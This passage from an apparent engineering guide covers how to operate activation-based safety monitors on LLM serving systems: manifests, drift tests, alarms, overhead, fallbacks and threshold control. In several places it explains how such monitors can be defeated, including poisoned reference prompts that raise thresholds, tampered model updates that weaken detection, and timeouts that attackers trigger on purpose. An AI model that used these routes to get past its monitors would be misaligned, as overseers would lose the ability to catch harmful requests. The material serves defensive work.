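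These attacks use whole activation vectors, so their success rate isn't a direct measure of how much a feature log reveals. A log of the 32 strongest features at every token could still be distinctive enough for the same kind of search. A log of 32 fixed features, most of them zero, contains much less information, but a single feature can be revealing if it fires on a person's name or a medical condition. Until someone has tested a log against such attacks, the operator should give it the same access limits and deletion dates as the messages.

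## Running a system that depends on unlabelled features

A log of feature values is as useful to other programs as it is to auditors. Suppose a fraud team notices in the log that index 14,149 fires on messages about stolen cards, and builds a gate that reads that feature. The team that trains the model doesn't know about the gate. When they release a new model, the gate keeps running and starts to block the wrong customers.

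### Undeclared consumers

Sculley, Holt and colleagues described this problem at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), before anyone built gates on sparse features. They called a program like the fraud gate an undeclared consumer because it uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. Even improving the model can harm such a program. If the model's scores have always been 0.1 too high, the program's threshold probably allows for the error, so correcting the scores will make the program miss cases.

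Ordinary software has a similar problem, which *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) calls "visibility debt", but it is easier to manage because a compiler can list every piece of code that calls a function. Sculley and colleagues point out that engineers rarely have such a tool for data. They also warn that the parts of a machine learning system affect one another, so "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if a gate adds the scores of a probe and a text classifier, a better probe can make the gate worse if the probe's remaining mistakes are the same as the classifier's.

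Undeclared consumers are still common. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes this to fast-moving teams that reuse AI components without registering them. The problem is worse when those consumers depend on feature indices. Developers who publish a score usually try to keep its meaning stable, but nobody who retrains a model tries to preserve what index 14,149 responds to. Duan calls the assumption that activations will stay stable an "implicit contract", which fine-tuning often breaks.

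In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim studied probes whose owners could not control when the model changed. In the worst case, an update raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC barely changed.

The best protection is to have the serving software give feature values only to programs with a registered manifest. The training team can then search the manifests before each release and warn the programs' owners.

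### What the manifest should pin

A manifest is a file that lists everything a monitor depends on. *vLLM Hook*, an IBM plug-in for the serving program vLLM, uses a simple one. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for detecting prompt injection, which lists a Granite model, 41 attention heads by layer and index, and the token position to read. It identifies the model only by name and has no threshold or numerical precision, so a production gate needs more. The values below are for an imaginary fraud gate. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does.

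| Field | Example | Why the gate depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the weights, settings and tokenizer | The same name can cover several versions |
| Prompt template | Hash of all text added around the user's message | Extra text changes the activations |
| Reading point | Residual stream after layer 12, every user token | Other layers represent things differently |
| Dictionary | Hash of the file, and the firing rule (TopK, k = 64) | Another rule makes other features fire |
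| Features | 14,149 and 31 others, with weights | An index means nothing without the dictionary |
| Pooling | Maximum over chunks of 128 tokens | Longer chunks can change the scores |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit, with the serving software's version | Rounding can switch borderline features |
| Threshold | 2.0, with the date and the harmless prompts used to set it | Nobody can check a bare number |
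| Action and fallback | Block; use a text classifier if there is no score | Staff need to know this during an outage |
| Owner | Fraud team, with a contact | The training team has to warn somebody |

The settings file is easy to forget. Two of the public updates Shire and Kim tested removed a 4,096-token limit on how far back attention could reach, and another enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens.

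Rakuten's monitor for personal data shows why the firing rule and chunk length belong in the file. At run time, Goodfire used a different firing rule from the one usually used with its type of dictionary. It also split texts into 128-token sections that overlapped by 32 tokens, partly because activations grow as a text gets longer, which can make a probe fail on lengths it wasn't trained on.

Reading activations can slightly change a model's output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, found that reading the residual stream of a small Qwen model left its output bit-for-bit identical. Reading two of the vectors used in attention changed the output at 16-bit precision, because it stopped the software from merging some calculations. An engineer who adds a reading point for one monitor should therefore retest the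 existing monitors.

### Fixed test inputs

The release script should first compare the manifest's hashes with the files in use. Matching hashes don't prove that the software is reading the right place, so the script should also run three sets of stored prompts:

- **About 50 prompts with recorded feature values.** If the model and dictionary haven't changed, the values should match apart from rounding. A mismatch reveals a wrong layer, a missing template or a renumbered dictionary. After a deliberate model update, the values will differ, and the engineer has to check whether each feature still follows its old pattern.
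- **At least 1,000 harmless prompts.** Their scores show whether the old threshold still gives the intended false positive rate.
- **Labelled target prompts for every type of harm.** Their scores show whether the monitor still catches what it should.

Shire and Kim use the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts to estimate the false positive rate after an update. Suppose these scores initially follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the prompts. If an update raises the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is only (2.33 − 0.8) / 1.2 = 1.28 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 10%.

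This check caught 91.8% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and passed 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 1.9% of these cases. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught more of them than either check but passed only 54.3% of the others, so engineers would probably learn to ignore it.

Harmless prompts can't show that a monitor has stopped detecting attacks. In another experiment, an attacker who controlled the model update weakened detection of one of three targeted types of harm in three out of five attempts. Neither the AUROC check nor the estimated false positive rate revealed this. Labelled prompts from all three types did, so an average over all types of harm isn't enough.

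### Firing-rate alarms

Between releases, an operator can count how often each feature fires on live traffic. A feature that fires on 2% of requests should fire about 200 times in 10,000 requests. If requests are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A count more than three standard deviations from 200, meaning below 158 or above 242, is worth investigating.

A count will fall outside this range by chance about once in 400 windows. Checking 32 features every hour means 768 checks a day, which produces about two false alarms. Requiring two unusual counts in a row removes nearly all of them. Rare features need longer windows. A feature that fires on 0.02% of requests will fire twice on average in a window of 10,000 requests, but has a 14% chance of not firing at all even when nothing is wrong. With 35,000 requests, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

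A change in traffic can also trigger the alarm. Suppose the feature fires on 1% of English requests and 6% of Japanese ones, and 20% of requests are Japanese. The overall rate is 2%. If the Japanese share doubles to 40%, the overall rate rises to 3%, even though the feature still fires at the same rate in each language. Separate counts for each language would make the cause obvious.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, which is false when they arrive in bursts. If requests arrive in groups of ten identical copies, the standard deviation rises from 14 to 44, and about three windows in ten fall outside the range. The operator can count each group of identical requests once, or set the range from the variation in past weeks instead of from the formula.

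Checking a feature's firing rate can miss a change in its meaning. After retraining, the feature at index 14,149 could respond to recipes instead of stolen cards and still fire on 2% of requests. Sculley and colleagues recommend a similar check, comparing how often a model predicts each label with how often the label occurs, but note that a model can pass it by always predicting the average. Rerunning the stored prompts and comparing the feature's values with the recorded ones would reveal the change.

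### The cost of reading activations

A linear probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Getting the activations out of the serving software is harder, because it is built for speed.

Batching saves time by combining tokens from many requests into a single matrix, with one row per token, so a monitor has to know which rows belong to which request. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) keeps only the last row. This works for one prompt at a time, but in a batch it would read only one of the requests.

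Serving software also records the sequence of operations on the graphics processor as a CUDA graph and replays it without involving the main processor. Engineers usually read activations with a hook, a Python function that runs when a layer finishes, but an ordinary hook doesn't run during a replay. The sample code therefore turns CUDA graphs off, which slows the model. If an engineer forgets to do this, the hook never runs, and a monitor that treats missing data as "no alarm" will look the same as one that has found no problems.

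Newer tools avoid this problem. *DMI-Lib* (Yu and colleagues) copies activations into a buffer on the graphics processor and exports them in the background. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which is built on vLLM, makes the monitors part of the CUDA graph. The current version of *vLLM Hook* also keeps CUDA graphs by default.

| Tool | Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch hooks | Export activations from seven points per layer | 34–60% overhead |
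| NNsight, a research tool | The same | 54–71% overhead |
| DMI-Lib | The same | 0.4–6.8% overhead |
| OrigaMI | Run one of nine light monitoring or steering programs | About 1.8% less throughput on average |
| OrigaMI | Run a full dictionary on one layer | 2.6–9.1% more time between tokens |
| OrigaMI | Run full dictionaries on five layers | 13.5–42.8% more time between tokens |

A gate needs less than the first three rows show, since those rows involve 224 to 280 reading points. It can compute its score on the graphics processor and export only the result, which takes a few bytes.

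Dictionaries also use memory that the server needs for conversations in progress. When Blum and colleagues ran five dictionaries on Llama 3.1 70B, the dictionaries took up 11.5 GB on each of four graphics processors, and the server handled about 35 requests at once instead of 50. A monitor that uses only 32 JumpReLU features can keep just their encoder rows, which take up about a quarter of a megabyte at 16-bit precision if activation vectors have 4,096 numbers.

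Probes save the most memory when the alternative is a separate safety model. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small Llama model with probes used 6.5 to 7.0 GB, and adding a separate safety model raised this to between 8.0 and 22.8 GB.

### Closed models

Customers of a closed model can usually see only its text, not its activations. They can run a small open model on the same text and monitor that model's activations instead, as Rakuten does. They then pay for a second model but decide when it changes, so an update by the main model's supplier can't break the monitor's features.

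A side model's activations reflect the text it reads and can't directly show what the main model is computing. This matters little for finding a phone number, but it could matter more for detecting deception that leaves no trace in the text. However, Oldfield, Im and colleagues found that reading activations from the original run gave only a small advantage in detecting hints and hidden instructions.

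### Shadow operation

A gate should first run in shadow mode, scoring real requests without blocking them, as Anthropic's jailbreak detector did for a month. The operator learns the real flag rate and the added delay, and can review flagged requests before the gate starts refusing any.

Before a new gate replaces an old one, the two should run side by side on the same requests. Suppose the old gate flags 50 of 100,000 requests and the new one flags 60. If only 20 requests appear on both lists, the gates disagree on 70, even though their totals are similar. People should review these 70 before the switch, because they are the requests that users would see handled differently.

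Shadow mode can't show how people react to being blocked. Innocent users may rephrase their questions, and attackers may search for wording that gets through. It makes sense to enforce the new gate on perhaps 1% of traffic at first and keep the old gate ready in case of trouble.

Once engineers have confirmed that the new gate works, they should delete the old one. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. A configuration change could also reactivate a forgotten gate that still reads an old index.

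### When the monitor gives no score

A gate needs a rule for requests that the monitor fails to score. A gate that fails open allows them, and one that fails closed refuses or delays them.

Whether a service should fail open or closed when its monitor goes down depends on the harm. Suppose the service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and the monitor is down for ten minutes. Failing open lets through about 0.7 attacks, while failing closed refuses about 6,900 harmless requests. If one missed attack is as bad as 1,000 refused harmless requests, failing open is much better. But if attackers can cause the outage, perhaps with very long prompts that make the monitor time out, they need to send only seven attacks during it to make failing closed better. Failing closed is also safer where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, as with help in making biological weapons.

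Overload can also leave a gate without scores for some requests. When Yu and colleagues exported activations from 325 points, the connection to the main processor couldn't keep up, and overhead was 575% to 726%. *DMI-Lib* can either slow the model until it has exported everything or skip some requests. In one test, skipping requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. That may be fine for a research log, but a gate would again have to fail open or closed on each skipped request.

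An independent text classifier is usually a better fallback than either. Because it reads the prompt and reply, it doesn't depend on the main model's layers or on a feature dictionary. It can also confirm an alarm before the gate acts, which is safer than blocking on one raw feature.

The classifier should also check a random sample of the requests that the monitor doesn't flag, to catch some of the monitor's misses. Sampling is a slow way to discover that the monitor has stopped working. In the example above, a 1% sample contains about one attack a day and has a 5% chance of containing none for three days. Sending a known harmful test prompt through the live system every hour would reveal the failure much sooner.

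Staff also need a quick way to turn off a faulty gate. According to Blum and colleagues, restarting vLLM without a monitor took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and about a minute for larger ones, and interrupted every request in progress. *OrigaMI* can switch a monitor off in microseconds without a restart.

### Who may change a threshold

Slightly raising a gate's threshold can disable the gate as effectively as deleting it. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping configuration in a repository and reviewing changes to it as carefully as changes to code. A sensible rule is that the engineer on duty may switch to the fallback during an incident, but a lasting change to the threshold needs approval from a second person, who sees the error rates before and after the change.

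The prompts used to set the threshold need the same protection. Suppose a program sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 harmless prompts. Anyone who can slip in ten harmful prompts with very high scores can raise the threshold to the lowest of those ten scores. When Shire and Kim tried this, the gate flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Setting the threshold automatically from live traffic is riskier still, because attackers don't need access to any files. When planted prompts made up 2% of that traffic, the gate flagged only 0.9% to 1.8% of harmful prompts. An automatic update should therefore limit how far the threshold can move and test the new value on labelled harmful prompts before using it.

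Sculley and colleagues also suggest limits on automatic actions. If a gate normally blocks 50 requests in 100,000, the operator might cap it at 500 until somebody has investigated, and send any further requests it flags to the text classifier.

### Failures and responses

| Failure | Symptom | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered program reads an index | Complaints after another team's release | Compare access records with the list of manifests | Register the program or remove its access |
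| A new dictionary renumbers the features | Alarms on unrelated subjects, perhaps at the usual rate | Stored prompts with recorded values | Restore the old dictionary, then match the features |
| A model update shifts the scores | More or fewer alarms on ordinary requests | Stored harmless prompts | Reset the threshold after review |
| An update weakens detection of one type of harm | Often none in live traffic | Labelled prompts for each type | Delay the release or use the text classifier |
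| A hook stops running | Missing scores, or no alarms at all | Hourly harmful test prompt | Switch to the fallback and repair the hook |
| Traffic changes | Firing rates move, but stored prompts score as before | Separate counts by language and product | Check error rates on recent traffic |
| One customer sends a burst | A sudden jump in one feature's count | Count identical requests once | Leave the monitor unchanged |
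| The monitor is overloaded | Slow replies or missing scores | Load test with very long prompts | Read fewer activations and export only scores |
| Somebody tampers with the reference prompts | The threshold jumps after a reset | Read the highest-scoring reference prompts | Restore the last approved prompts and threshold |
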